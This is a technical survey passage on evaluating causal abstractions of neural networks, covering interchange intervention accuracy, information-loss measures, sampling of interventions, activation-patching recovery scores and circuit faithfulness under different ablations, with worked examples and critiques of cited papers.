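For example, suppose L, M and H give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 after the same intervention. The distance is 0.100 from L to M and 0.082 from M to H. These add up to 0.182, slightly more than the distance of 0.180 from L to H. The square root is essential because without it the steps are 0.0100 and 0.0067, which add up to much less than the 0.0324 from L to H.

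Distances based on numerical values can break the second property. Rounding does this in the adder, where k was as high as 10. Rischel and Weichwald note that such distances also add up along a chain if no translation moves two values further apart, which means k is at most 1.

A high-level intervention can also correspond to several low-level ones, in which case Rischel and Weichwald require the modeler to give each a probability. In the cholesterol example, "raise total cholesterol" could stand for many diets. The model that includes only total cholesterol has a small error if doctors prescribe only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, and a larger error if they might prescribe any diet. Choosing at random from the low-level interventions is another kind of processing, so it doesn't affect the argument above.

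The same reasoning can link a model to the real system. If experiments show that M is within 0.05 of reality, and H is within 0.10 of M, then H is within 0.15 of reality, and the experiments don't have to be repeated for H. This is less useful for studying neural networks, because researchers can usually run the network and compare H with it directly.

The bound gets weaker as a chain gets longer. Nine steps with an error of 0.10 each give a bound of 0.90, which is above the maximum distance, so it rules nothing out. The total error can also be smaller than the first step's error, because the second step can cancel it, so a good score for H is not evidence that M is accurate.

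Within a single pair of models, adding the errors for X's effect on Y and Y's effect on Z also doesn't give a limit on the error for X's effect on Z. Suppose that in the low-level model, X is a fair coin flip, Y copies X, and Z is "yes" if X and Y differ and "no" otherwise. The high-level model is the same, except that Z is a separate coin flip. Setting X has the same effect on Y in both models. Setting Y also has the same effect on Z, because X stays random and Z is "yes" half the time. But when X is set, Y copies it, so Z is always "no" in the low-level model and still "yes" half the time in the high-level model, a distance of 0.46. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, prove that this can happen, and that zero error for setting each of two variables separately doesn't guarantee zero error for setting them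 together. Finding the question with the largest error may therefore require checking every question, and ten high-level variables give 57,002 of them.

### Perfect consistency with almost no information

Like the other errors, the Jensen–Shannon error is zero for an algorithm that always outputs "a number". If every high-level variable has only one possible value, both routes always end in that value. An automated search for the abstraction with the lowest error could therefore return a model that predicts nothing.

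Zennaro and colleagues (2022) add a penalty for lost information. They use the high-level model's distribution to rebuild a distribution over all the low-level variables. When several low-level values translate to the same high-level value, the rebuilt distribution divides the high-level value's probability evenly among them. The information loss is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the rebuilt distribution and the original low-level distribution.

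They calculate information loss for a high-level model that gives the correct cancer rates of 12% and 62%, and so has zero abstraction error. Its loss is 0.44. A model with only one possible value has a lower loss, 0.37, although it can't predict anything about smoking or cancer. This happens because the first model has 80% of people smoking when nobody intervenes, while the true figure is 24%. Changing 80% to 20% reduces its loss to 0.24. Information loss thus reflects both missing detail and incorrect base rates, and someone who cares only about the effects of interventions may not mind the incorrect base rates.

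Zennaro and colleagues (2023) instead measure information loss under interventions. Their four measures differ in whether the intervention starts in the low-level or the high-level model, and in where the results are compared. As before, going from the high level to the low level means dividing probability evenly. The last column gives the errors for the smoking example if smoking and cancer each have only one value in the high-level model.

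| Measure | Intervention starts in | Comparison takes place in | Error of the one-value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency (IC) | Low-level model | High-level model | 0 |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | Low-level model | Low-level model | 0.30 |
| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | High-level model | High-level model | 0 |
| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | High-level model | Low-level model | 0.09 |

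IC is Rischel's original error. IIL is high because dividing the single cancer value evenly gives a cancer rate of 50%, whereas the true rate is 12% if nobody smokes. ISC compares 50% with 37%, the true rate when half of people are made to smoke.

IIL is always at least as large as IC and ISC, and both are always at least as large as ISIL, so a low IIL guarantees that the other three are low. (The paper lists zero error for one-value models as a property of IC alone, but this ordering means that ISIL must be zero for them too.) Requiring a low IIL is often too strict for an explanation, because abstraction is meant to leave out detail. The requirement suits someone who wants to replace part of a detailed model with a simple one and feed its results back into the rest.

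Zennaro and colleagues tested this on a simulated health model in which smoking eventually affects car accidents. They replaced part of the model with an abstraction and predicted the accident rate. The correct rates were 68% if nobody smokes and 77% if everyone does. The abstraction with the lowest IC gave 26% and 34%, and the one with the lowest IIL gave 43% and 68%. But the abstraction with the lowest IC was better at its own task, matching the health index after translation. For non-smokers, its two routes gave 61% and 60%, compared with 41% and 50% for the abstraction with the lowest IIL.

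All four measures compare distributions, not individual cases. As the 2023 paper points out, two models can send the same proportion of patients for further tests without sending the same patients. This matters for neural networks if a researcher treats the input as random. Suppose a network outputs "yes" for half of its inputs and "no" for the rest, and an algorithm always outputs the opposite. Their output distributions are identical, so the distance is zero. To detect the disagreement, the researcher has to compare the two models on each input separately.

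### When the errors do not add

Zennaro and colleagues present a proof that all four measures obey the sum bound. Méloux and colleagues disagree, and write that this stochastic treatment does not preserve the "compositionality of valid abstractions". In other words, two abstractions with zero error might combine into one with nonzero error.

The objection is wrong for IC. IC only translates upward, so the four-step argument above applies to it, and two errors of zero give a total of zero. The other three measures also translate downward by dividing probability evenly. The 2023 proof has a gap for these measures because it assumes that dividing evenly in two stages gives the same result as dividing evenly once.

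This assumption can fail. For example, suppose X can be 1, 2 or 3, and Y is "yes" only if X is 1. The middle model merges 2 and 3 into "other", and the top model merges all three values into one.

- **From the low-level model to the middle model:** the middle model gives "yes" for 1 and "no" for "other". This is always correct, so ISIL is 0.
- **From the middle model to the top model:** dividing evenly between 1 and "other" makes Y "yes" half the time. The top model gives a probability of 1/2, so ISIL is again 0.
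- **From the low-level model to the top model:** dividing evenly among 1, 2 and 3 makes Y "yes" a third of the time. The top model still gives 1/2, so ISIL is 0.12.

The two-stage division gives the three values probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the direct division gives them 1/3 each. IIL and ISC can fail for the same reason. The objection is therefore correct for three of the four measures, but the cause is the even division, not the use of probabilities. Rischel and Weichwald avoid the problem by specifying the probability of each way to carry out a high-level intervention and keeping those probabilities when they combine steps. The four measures also obey the bound if, at each step, every value stands for the same number of lower-level values.

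Méloux and colleagues need a similar condition for their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), which averages errors over sampled interventions. They prove the sum bound for total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". Their proof assumes that the interventions sampled at different levels match. If interventions are instead sampled evenly at each level, the same three-value example breaks the bound. When the top model always answers "yes", the first step has an error of 0 and the second an error of 1/2, but the direct error is 2/3. The CAE still has one advantage over ISIL, which is that two steps that are correct for every intervention always combine into one that is too.

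### Continuous variables and changing environments

Rischel and Weichwald's error and all the measures from the three papers by Zennaro and colleagues require every variable to have a finite number of possible values. Mechanisms and translations can then be written as tables of probabilities, and "divide evenly" has a clear meaning. A neural network's activations are continuous, so a researcher using these measures must first sort the activations into a finite number of groups. Applying the Jensen–Shannon distance directly to continuous values would treat a prediction of 40 and a prediction of 40.001, each made with certainty, as completely different. The CAE can handle continuous variables, as can the error in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026).

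Felekis and colleagues want an abstraction to keep working when conditions change. They call the distribution of everything a model takes from outside its environment. An abstraction that someone fits to data from one hospital, for example, might fail at another with older patients, even if the causal mechanisms are the same. Their error treats environments and interventions separately:

error = G over environments ρ of [ H over interventions i of D( τ(L's result), H's result ) ]

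Here G and H outside the inner brackets are aggregation rules, such as the mean or the maximum, and D is a distance between the two results.

When they fit an abstraction, they use the maximum over environments and the mean over interventions, which is the reverse of the average error defined by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern.

The maximum can't cover every possible environment, so it is limited to those within a chosen radius of the observed one, measured by Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance is roughly how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. A radius of zero means trusting the observed environment completely, while a very large radius requires the abstraction to work in almost every environment.

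For abstractions that multiply the low-level values by a matrix T, they prove a limit on the worst-case error:

worst-case error ≤ the mean over interventions of (z + r_H + r_L × ‖T‖)²

Here z is the size of the mismatch in the observed environment, r_L and r_H are the largest permitted shifts in the low-level and high-level data, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a shift. The bound comes from the triangle inequality, and ‖T‖ plays the same role as k earlier. For example, if z is 3 for every intervention, both shifts are at most 1, and T can at most double a shift, then the squared error is 9 in the observed environment and at most (3 + 1 + 2)² = 36 in any permitted environment.

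When the test data had little or no added noise, the robust method was slightly less accurate on two simulated tasks with linear mechanisms than an otherwise similar method that ignored changes in the environment. It was more accurate when there was more noise, and on a nonlinear version of one task it was more accurate even without noise. With noise added to all the test data, its mean error on a battery manufacturing dataset was 297, compared with 320 for the non-robust method, but the standard deviations were around 150, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. On colored images of digits, the robust method's error was 215 and the non-robust method's was 22,201, although a simpler method that also ignored changes in the environment had an error of 471.

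The guarantee covers only environments within the radius, so the radius has to be large enough to include the true environment. Felekis and colleagues show how to choose it from the number of samples. For models with more than two variables, halving the required radius takes about 2^d times as many samples, where d is the number of variables in the larger model. That is 64 times as many for their six-variable lung cancer model and about 10^30 times for a network layer with 100 neurons.

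## Choosing which interventions to count

IIA is an average over interventions, so it depends on which ones are included. In the logic task, for example, suppose again that a site holds only o3, while the hypothesis is that it holds the final answer, o5, which is o4 OR o3. A swap then fails when o3 is false in the source and o4 differs between the two inputs.

If the site held only o3, the rest of the network made no mistakes, and o1, o2 and o3 were independent and each true half the time, the IIA for independently drawn pairs would be 1 − 3/16 = 0.8125. Li and colleagues measured about 0.78 at the real site.

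We can also count only the swaps that should change the output, which are those between inputs with different values of o5. Since o5 is true with probability 5/8, they make up 2 × 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 of all swaps. In total, 12/64 of all swaps fail, including 9/64 in this group. (In the other 3/64, o5 is true in both inputs but the swap makes the network output false.) The IIA for this group is therefore 1 − 9/30 = 0.70.

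| Swaps counted | Share of all swaps | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| All independent pairs | 100% | 0.81 |
| Swaps that should change the output | 47% | 0.70 |
| Swaps that should leave the output unchanged | 53% | 0.91 |
| Swaps between inputs that differ in o4 | 37.5% | 0.50 |
| Swaps between inputs with the same o4 | 62.5% | 1.00 |

Testing only the failing pairs would give an IIA of 0, and mixing them with other pairs can give any score up to 1, even though the network, the site and the hypothesis stay the same. Readers therefore can't interpret an IIA of 0.81 unless they know the intervention distribution, which is the probability with which the researcher draws each intervention to test.

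### Drawing the base and source inputs

The simplest method is to draw both inputs independently from the task's data. Geiger and colleagues did this for their language models in 2021. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network got right and ran all million ordered pairs. The resulting score estimates how often the explanation is right for a random pair of ordinary inputs.

A random sample contains few rare inputs. If o4 were true in only 1% of inputs, the IIA in the idealized logic task would be 0.99, even though half of the swaps between inputs that differ in o4 would fail. Drawing equally from inputs with o4 true and o4 false would lower the score to 0.75. Balanced sampling is better for finding mistakes, but the score no longer estimates how often they occur in ordinary use.

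Another method is to use pairs that differ in only one respect. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, pair prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet" with a version with a singular subject, and check whether the network continues with "is" or "are". If a swap changes the verb, the subject's number must be responsible, because nothing else differs. But such pairs can't reveal a dependence on anything that stays the same. In the logic task, pairs that differ only in o3 give the false hypothesis a perfect score.

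Benchmarks often fix the input pairs in advance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB, an interpretability benchmark that assigns each input a fixed partner. This makes teams' results comparable, but if the list lacks a certain kind of pair, no team is tested on it.

The choice of which source to pair with each base may matter less for training an alignment than for testing one. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, shuffling which source went with which base during training lowered accuracy only from 89.94% to 89.87%. When the training targets were the known correct answers for each pair, shuffling lowered accuracy from 91.40% to 90.06%. The logic task, however, shows that the choice of test pairs can matter a great deal.

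### Swaps that should change nothing

A site that has no effect on the output can still have an IIA well above zero. In the logic task, swapping such a site leaves the base's answer unchanged, and that answer matches the source's o5 in 34 of 64 swaps, so the IIA is 0.53.

To avoid giving credit for this, Geiger and colleagues called a pair "impactful" if the swap changes the algorithm's output, and they calculated their success rates from such pairs. A site with no effect then scores 0. (Another solution is to keep all the pairs and rescale the score against a baseline.)

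However, the swaps that should change nothing are useful for detecting a site that holds too much. Suppose a site is hypothesized to hold only o3 but really holds o5. After a swap, the network outputs the source's o5, but the hypothesis predicts the base's o4 OR the source's o3. The two outputs differ in the same 3 in 16 swaps as before, so the overall IIA is again 0.81. The IIA is now 0.875 on swaps that should change the output and 0.775 on swaps that shouldn't. Counting only impactful pairs therefore makes this false claim look better, though it made the original one look worse.

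Reporting the two groups separately, as the RAVEL benchmark does, is therefore more informative. RAVEL tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity, such as the language spoken in a city, without changing others, such as its continent. The "cause" score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the "isolation" score measures how often the other facts stay the same.

An intervention that does nothing would have perfect isolation, so a high isolation score means little on its own. Li and colleagues tested a method that trains for both goals at once, using the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The method's IIA for language on new examples was only 14.3%. They concluded that it had kept language separate from the other facts by losing most of the information about language.

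### How many variables to change at once

Changing one variable at a time makes failures easy to interpret, because each failed swap involves a particular variable and site. But some mistakes appear only when several variables change together. For example, if an output is A OR B and both are true, changing either one alone leaves the output true. The number of possible combinations of variables doubles with each added variable, so researchers usually have to test a sample of the joint changes.

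*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tested how much the sampling rule matters. The low-level model was a small network with two hidden layers of 512 units each, which recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with more than 98% accuracy. The high-level models were versions of the same network with 64, 128 or 256 units in the second hidden layer. A person could not read these smaller networks as algorithms, but the test is still whether they respond to internal changes as the original does.

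Asiaee made the smaller models in four ways:

- Hard pruning sets units to zero and removes their outgoing weights.
- Soft replacement merges units using learned linear formulas.
- Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least across the training images.
- Random pruning removes units at random.

Each trial used two images. Each remaining unit independently had a probability p of taking its value from the second image instead of the first. Asiaee made the corresponding change in the original network and checked whether the two networks chose the same digit. With 256 units, this changes about 26 units on average at p = 0.1 and 128 at p = 0.5.

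The table gives the share of trials in which they agreed, with a dash where Asiaee reports no figure.

| Method | p | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft replacement | 0.1 | 0.929 | 0.956 | 0.984 |
| Soft replacement | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.483 | 0.559 |
| Variance-based pruning | 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.917 | 0.990 |
| Variance-based pruning | 0.5 | 0.364 | 0.493 | 0.689 |
| Random pruning | 0.1 | – | – | 0.954 |
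| Random pruning | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.401 | 0.521 |

With 256 units, the network pruned by variance disagrees with the original network in 1% of trials at p = 0.1 and in 31% at p = 0.5. None of the twelve smaller networks reaches a score of 0.90 at p = 0.5, but at least six do at p = 0.1.

Hard pruning scored about 0.10 at p = 0.5 however many units were left, which is what guessing among ten digits would give. It did no better at p = 0.1 with 384 of the 512 units left, where random pruning scored 0.988. The experiment may have implemented hard pruning incorrectly, so these scores are weak evidence against the method.

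The order of the methods is more stable than the scores. Soft replacement is best with 64 units at both values of p, and variance-based pruning is best with 256. With 128 units, soft replacement leads by 0.956 to 0.917 at p = 0.1, and variance-based pruning leads by 0.493 to 0.483 at p = 0.5. The second lead is well within the 0.046 margin of error, so the experiment doesn't establish that the order reverses. The size of the lead does change considerably. With 256 units, variance-based pruning's lead over soft replacement grows from 0.006 to 0.130.

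The choice of p also affects how much the measure of disagreement matters. For one fixed explanation, Asiaee compared right-or-wrong scoring with two measures that use the network's full output, one of them based on KL divergence and capped to stay between 0 and 1. When p was 0.2 or less, all three scores were between 0.94 and 0.99, with overlapping margins of error. At p = 0.5, the right-or-wrong score was 0.674 and the KL-based score was 0.578, a difference too large to attribute to sampling. Unlike right-or-wrong scoring, the KL-based score counts it as a disagreement when two networks choose the same digit with different degrees of confidence.

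Asiaee writes, "Changing p changes the claim being certified". A score at p = 0.1 applies to small internal changes, and a score at p = 0.5 applies to drastic ones. Neither value is correct in general, and Asiaee recommends reporting results for several distributions, including weak and strong interventions. Fixing p doesn't make the test the same for all models. At p = 0.1, about six units change in a model with 64 units, and about 26 change in a model with 256.

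### Real values and freely set values

A low score at p = 0.5 may mean that the smaller network describes the original poorly, or that the test put the original into a state that no image would produce. In the second case, the disagreement may have little to do with how the original normally works.

Interchange interventions reduce this risk because every value comes from a real input. Other interventions set activations freely, for example by adding a chosen vector or multiplying by a constant. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply values by as much as 15.

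Free values let us test cases that swaps can't. In the network that adds three digits, the first two digits sum to at most 18 on any real input, so a swap can't show what happens if that sum is 30. Free values are also useful to someone who plans to steer a network by adding vectors to its activations, because they need to know how it responds to those vectors. But a failure at 30 is not a reason to reject an explanation that is only meant to cover sums of two digits.

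An intervention can produce an unrealistic state even when every value it uses comes from a real input, because the combination of values can be new. Grant and colleagues prove this with a site of two neurons whose activations always lie within a circle of radius r. Measured from the center, one input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's from the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center, outside the circle. The same problem arises for most other shapes, though not for a box with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured three common types of intervention, including swaps, and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution.

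If an intervention puts the activations in an unusual state, but the later layers don't respond to the direction in which the activations moved, the change is harmless to a claim about the output. It is a serious problem if the unusual state activates a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use, and that part happens to produce the predicted answer. IIA counts this as a success, although the network got the answer by a different mechanism.

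Liu and Chen studied this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways had no effect on any test prompt but could become active after an intervention. Liu and Chen could tell which successes depended on the pathways by switching them off and repeating the intervention.

They paid particular attention to distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in a layer where swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts. One task was to continue a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that" with the right pronoun. When DAS trained on models with pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of its successes on this task came mostly from those pathways. Training for a high IIA can therefore favor interventions that work for the wrong reason.

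These pathways were artificial, so we can't infer from the result how common the problem is in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task, matching verbs to subjects, but Liu and Chen got it with a version of DAS deliberately kept away from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. Their check could also miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

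Real values are the better default for claims about how a network normally works, and it's worth checking whether later activations still look normal after the swap.

### Which low-level change stands for a high-level one

There may be many ways to set a high-level variable to a given value in the network. In the adder, a researcher could set the sum of the first two digits to 9 by using the activation from 4 + 5, 3 + 6 or 0 + 9. These activations may differ, and the network may respond differently to each.

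Beckers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thermostat. In principle, one could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A model that predicts how people feel in a 70°F room would then be badly wrong, but nobody who turns up the heating means to do this. If the heater has a fan, a fairly even temperature is much more likely.

Like Rischel and Weichwald, they give each low-level intervention i a probability, Pr(i | j), of being the way in which someone carries out the high-level intervention j. They call this an intervention distribution, though it is narrower than the distribution over all tested interventions discussed so far. The error becomes

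the minimum over context maps τ_U of the maximum, over j, of the sum over u and i of Pr(u) × Pr(i | j) × d(τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), j))

This averages over contexts and over the ways to carry out j, but still takes the worst high-level intervention. Suppose the model of the room is off by 0.5 degrees when the heat is even and by 40 degrees in the odd arrangement, which has a probability of 0.001. The worst-case error is 40 degrees, but the average is about 0.54. Every low-level intervention that translates to j must have positive probability, but the definition sets no minimum, so an unlikely one can have almost no effect on the average.

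The choice of source in an interchange intervention determines these probabilities, though people usually don't state them. In the earlier example, a site was claimed to hold o5 but held only o3. If inputs are random, 80% of sources with o5 true also have o3 true, and for these the swap always works. The other 20% have o3 false and o4 true. They make the network output the base's o4, which is wrong three times out of four, so the error for "set o5 to true" is 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.15. The error would be close to 0 if nearly all the sources had o3 true, and close to 0.75 if nearly all had o3 false.

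When the intervention sets o5 to false, every source has both o3 and o4 false. The swap fails when the base's o4 is true, so the error is 0.25. With random inputs and right-or-wrong scoring, the definition by Beckers and colleagues gives the larger of the two errors, 0.25, while the error from ordinary IIA is 0.19.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, build these probabilities into the high-level model itself. They call an abstraction lossy if it maps low-level values with different effects to the same high-level value, as total cholesterol does with LDL and HDL.

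The main example is about health insurance, with two cheap plans and an expensive one. Claims succeed 90% of the time under cheap plan 1 and 10% of the time under cheap plan 2. A data scientist who records only "cheap" or "expensive" wants to know how often claims would succeed if people got a cheap plan. The rate could be anything from 10% to 90%, depending on how often "cheap" means plan 1.

Xia and Bareinboim consider several ways to choose the weights:

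- Always using the same plan, or using each half the time, is arbitrary, especially if one plan is much more common.
- Using the plan that each person would have had anyway fails for people who would have had the expensive plan, and nobody can usually observe it after an intervention.
- Using the plans' overall proportions ignores relevant information, such as which company sells the insurance.

They prefer to use the proportions given the variables that directly influence the choice of plan. At company A, 80% of customers with cheap plans have plan 1, so the effect of "cheap" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company B, only 20% have plan 1, and the effect is 0.26. If 70% of people use company A, the overall effect is 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.596. (The paper first gives company A's share as 50%, which would make the overall effect 0.5, but its later calculation uses 70%.)

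When the high-level model groups the cheap plans together, it needs an extra arrow from company to claim approval. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. After the grouping, the company gives additional information about which cheap plan a person has. In a test with colored images of digits, a model without the corresponding arrow failed to learn the correct answer, while a model with the arrow had less error as the amount of data grew.

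Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model built in this way agrees with the low-level one on every question that can be put in high-level terms. But the agreement holds only for the chosen weights. If company A stopped selling plan 1, the success rate for its cheap plans would be 10%, not 74%. Similarly, a high IIA from swaps is evidence about the activation patterns that real sources produce, but not about setting the same variable by adding a vector, which may produce a pattern that none of the sources had.

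### What to report with a score

Asiaee proposes a short checklist for reporting scores. It includes the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and the quantity being averaged, along with a confidence interval. For interchange interventions, a reader needs the following details to know what a score means:

- **Inputs:** where the base and source inputs come from, which ones the researcher excluded, and how they were paired.
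- **Expected changes:** what share of the swaps should change the output, with separate scores for those that should and those that shouldn't.
- **Variables:** which variables the test changes, how many at once, and how often it uses each combination.
- **Values:** whether the values come from real inputs, whether the researcher rescaled them, and how often each low-level pattern stands for a given high-level value.
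- **Scoring:** how the researcher measures a single disagreement and combines the results.

For the idealized logic task, a report could give the IIA for o5 as 0.81 over independent pairs of inputs, with o1, o2 and o3 each true half the time and no inputs excluded. It would also specify that each swap replaces the whole activation at one site with its value on the source input, and that the IIA is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. The IIA is 0.70 on the 47% of swaps that should change the output and 0.91 on the rest.

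## Reporting the fraction of behaviour explained

Researchers often say that an explanation accounts for some percentage of a behavior, such as 90%. Such a percentage needs two reference points, one for explaining nothing and one for explaining everything. An IIA of 0.81 doesn't by itself mean that 81% of the behavior is explained, because a swap that has no effect on the network can also score well above zero.

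### The recovery score

The usual reference points come from three runs of a language model, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as follows:

1. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should continue with "Paris".
2. The corrupted run uses a prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
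3. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again but gives one part of the network the activation it had in the clean run.

This is an interchange intervention with the corrupted prompt as the base and the clean prompt as the source. Instead of checking whether the answer is right, researchers measure how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" in each run. They usually use the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a word before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Then

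recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A recovery of 0 means the patch left the preference at its corrupted level, and 1 means the patch restored it to its clean level. So "this part explains 90% of the behavior" means that restoring the part closes 90% of the gap in preference between two particular runs.

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 75%. If the corrupted prompt were about a landmark in Madrid, the model might have no preference between Paris and Rome, and the corrupted value would be 0. A patched value of 2 would then be a recovery of only 50%. (In practice the patched value would change too, because the patched run starts from the corrupted prompt.)

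The fraction recovered also depends on the unit. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only likely answers, the three logit differences correspond to probabilities of 98%, 2% and 88% for "Paris", so the recovery is about 90% in probability instead of 75% in logits. A weaker patch that raised the logit difference from −4 to −2 would recover 25% in logits but only about 10% in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. They recommend using several measures, including one like the logit difference.

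Zhang and Nanda tested how much the type of corruption matters by comparing two methods. One replaces the key words, as in the Colosseum example, and the other adds random noise to the model's representation of them. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2-small, they restored groups of neighboring layers to find where the model recalls facts. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With replaced words, the peak barely stood out. Across different group sizes, the peaks with noise were two to five times as high as those with replaced words. The two methods also picked out different parts of GPT-2-small on another task.

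Zhang and Nanda prefer replacing words, because noise can put the network into states that no real prompt produces. But replacing a word leaves intact everything the two prompts have in common. A city completes both landmark prompts, so the recovery gives no information about how the model determines that a city should come next.

### Putting IIA on the same scale

IIA needs a similar adjustment, with a baseline in place of the corrupted run:

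rescaled IIA = (IIA − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In the logic task, doing nothing scores 0.53 (34 of 64 swaps). The site that holds only o3 scores 0.81 (52 of 64) when tested on the claim that it holds o5, so its rescaled IIA is (52 − 34)/(64 − 34) = 0.60.

The rescaled score is lower than the site's 0.70 on output-changing swaps alone because it also subtracts the 3 swaps where intervening at the site gives a wrong answer but not intervening would give the right one.

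Other baselines give different scores. A majority-label baseline always gives the most common answer. The hypothesis predicts "true" in 5/8 of swaps, so this baseline scores 0.625. A random-alignment baseline applies the same test to randomly chosen sites. If nine in ten of these sites had no effect and the tenth held o5, their average IIA would be 0.9 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.58.

| Baseline | Its IIA | Rescaled IIA of the site | What a positive result means |
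|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.53 | 0.60 | The swap is better than leaving the network alone |
| Random alignment | 0.58 | 0.56 | The site is better than a typical site |
| Majority label | 0.625 | 0.50 | The swap is better than always answering "true" |

A rescaled score can be negative. For example, a site with no effect scores −0.25 against the majority-label baseline. It's best to report the raw score and the baseline alongside the rescaled score.

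A random baseline is often easy to beat, especially for circuits, which are sets of network parts and connections that supposedly carry out a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beats all 100. This shows that not just any set of that size would do, but a random set may fail simply because it has no unbroken path from the input to the answer.

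*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a harder baseline for IIA, which swaps the whole activation at a site instead of selected directions within it. In some layers, this swap was enough to locate a variable. A method that searches for directions in those layers has to score higher than the whole-activation swap before we can credit its success to the directions.

### Three heads or thirteen

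The most studied circuit in a language model identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2-small should answer "Mary". The model has 144 attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. Asiaee restored sets of these heads from the clean run and measured how much of the logit difference between the two names this recovered, limiting each prompt's recovery to between 0 and 1.

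| Heads restored | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 |
| 7 | 0.959 |
| 9 | 0.970 |
| 11 | 0.971 |
| 13 | 0.972 |

The estimates for 3 and 13 heads differ by 0.008, which may be due to chance. The tighter of Asiaee's two statistical methods gives each estimate a margin of about 0.005, so the ranges (0.959–0.969 and 0.967–0.977) overlap slightly. The other method gives a margin of 0.070. Overlapping ranges don't rule out a real difference, though. A more sensitive test would run both circuits on the same prompts and average the per-prompt differences. Asiaee recommends this test and uses it for the digit-recognition networks, but doesn't report it for these circuits.

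If the difference is real, the ten extra heads recover 0.008 of the 0.036 that the three heads leave unrecovered, or about 22%. Asiaee fairly describes the recovery scores as showing signs of diminishing returns, but the scores don't establish that the ten extra heads hardly matter to the model.

The three heads are "name movers", which copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the answer. They depend on earlier heads to copy the right name, and some of those heads detect that "John" appears twice. Restoring the name movers' activations from the clean run also restores the earlier heads' effect on them, even if the earlier heads themselves are still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda describe parts that pass this kind of test as a cross-section of the circuit, since the relevant information passes through them but other parts may have computed it.

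### Changing the ablation

Researchers can also test a circuit in the opposite direction by running the clean prompt and ablating everything outside the circuit. Ablating a part means replacing its activation to remove the information it carries. The replacement can be zero, the part's mean activation over many prompts, or its activation on another prompt (resampling). Papers on circuits call the resulting score "faithfulness", which is narrower than the word's other meaning of agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions.

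The researchers who discovered the indirect-object circuit reported that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several other ways:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score.
- Resampling gave lower scores than using the mean, although for connections the difference could have been chance.
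- Ablating heads at every word, instead of sparing the positions where the circuit supposedly uses them, lowered the score.
- Calculating the mean activation from more prompts raised the score.
- The score was higher for sentences that begin with the repeated name, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for".

The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median well above 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that such a result would have made the discoverers much less confident in their circuit.

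They also show that the correct circuit can depend on the type of ablation. In one example, a tiny network built from a known program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit works without the connection, but setting the connection to zero destroys the information, so the circuit needs it. Similarly, they suggest zero ablation for a circuit that should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only has to choose the name.

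Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that different ablations can rank the same circuits in different orders, so the choice of ablation matters when choosing between circuits. They made same-sized variants of known circuits by swapping some of their connections for others, then counted the pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts.

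One task was to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start. The worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs with resampling, 6.2% with mean ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. In those pairs, it was worse by an average of about 1 percentage point with resampling and about 26 with zero ablation.

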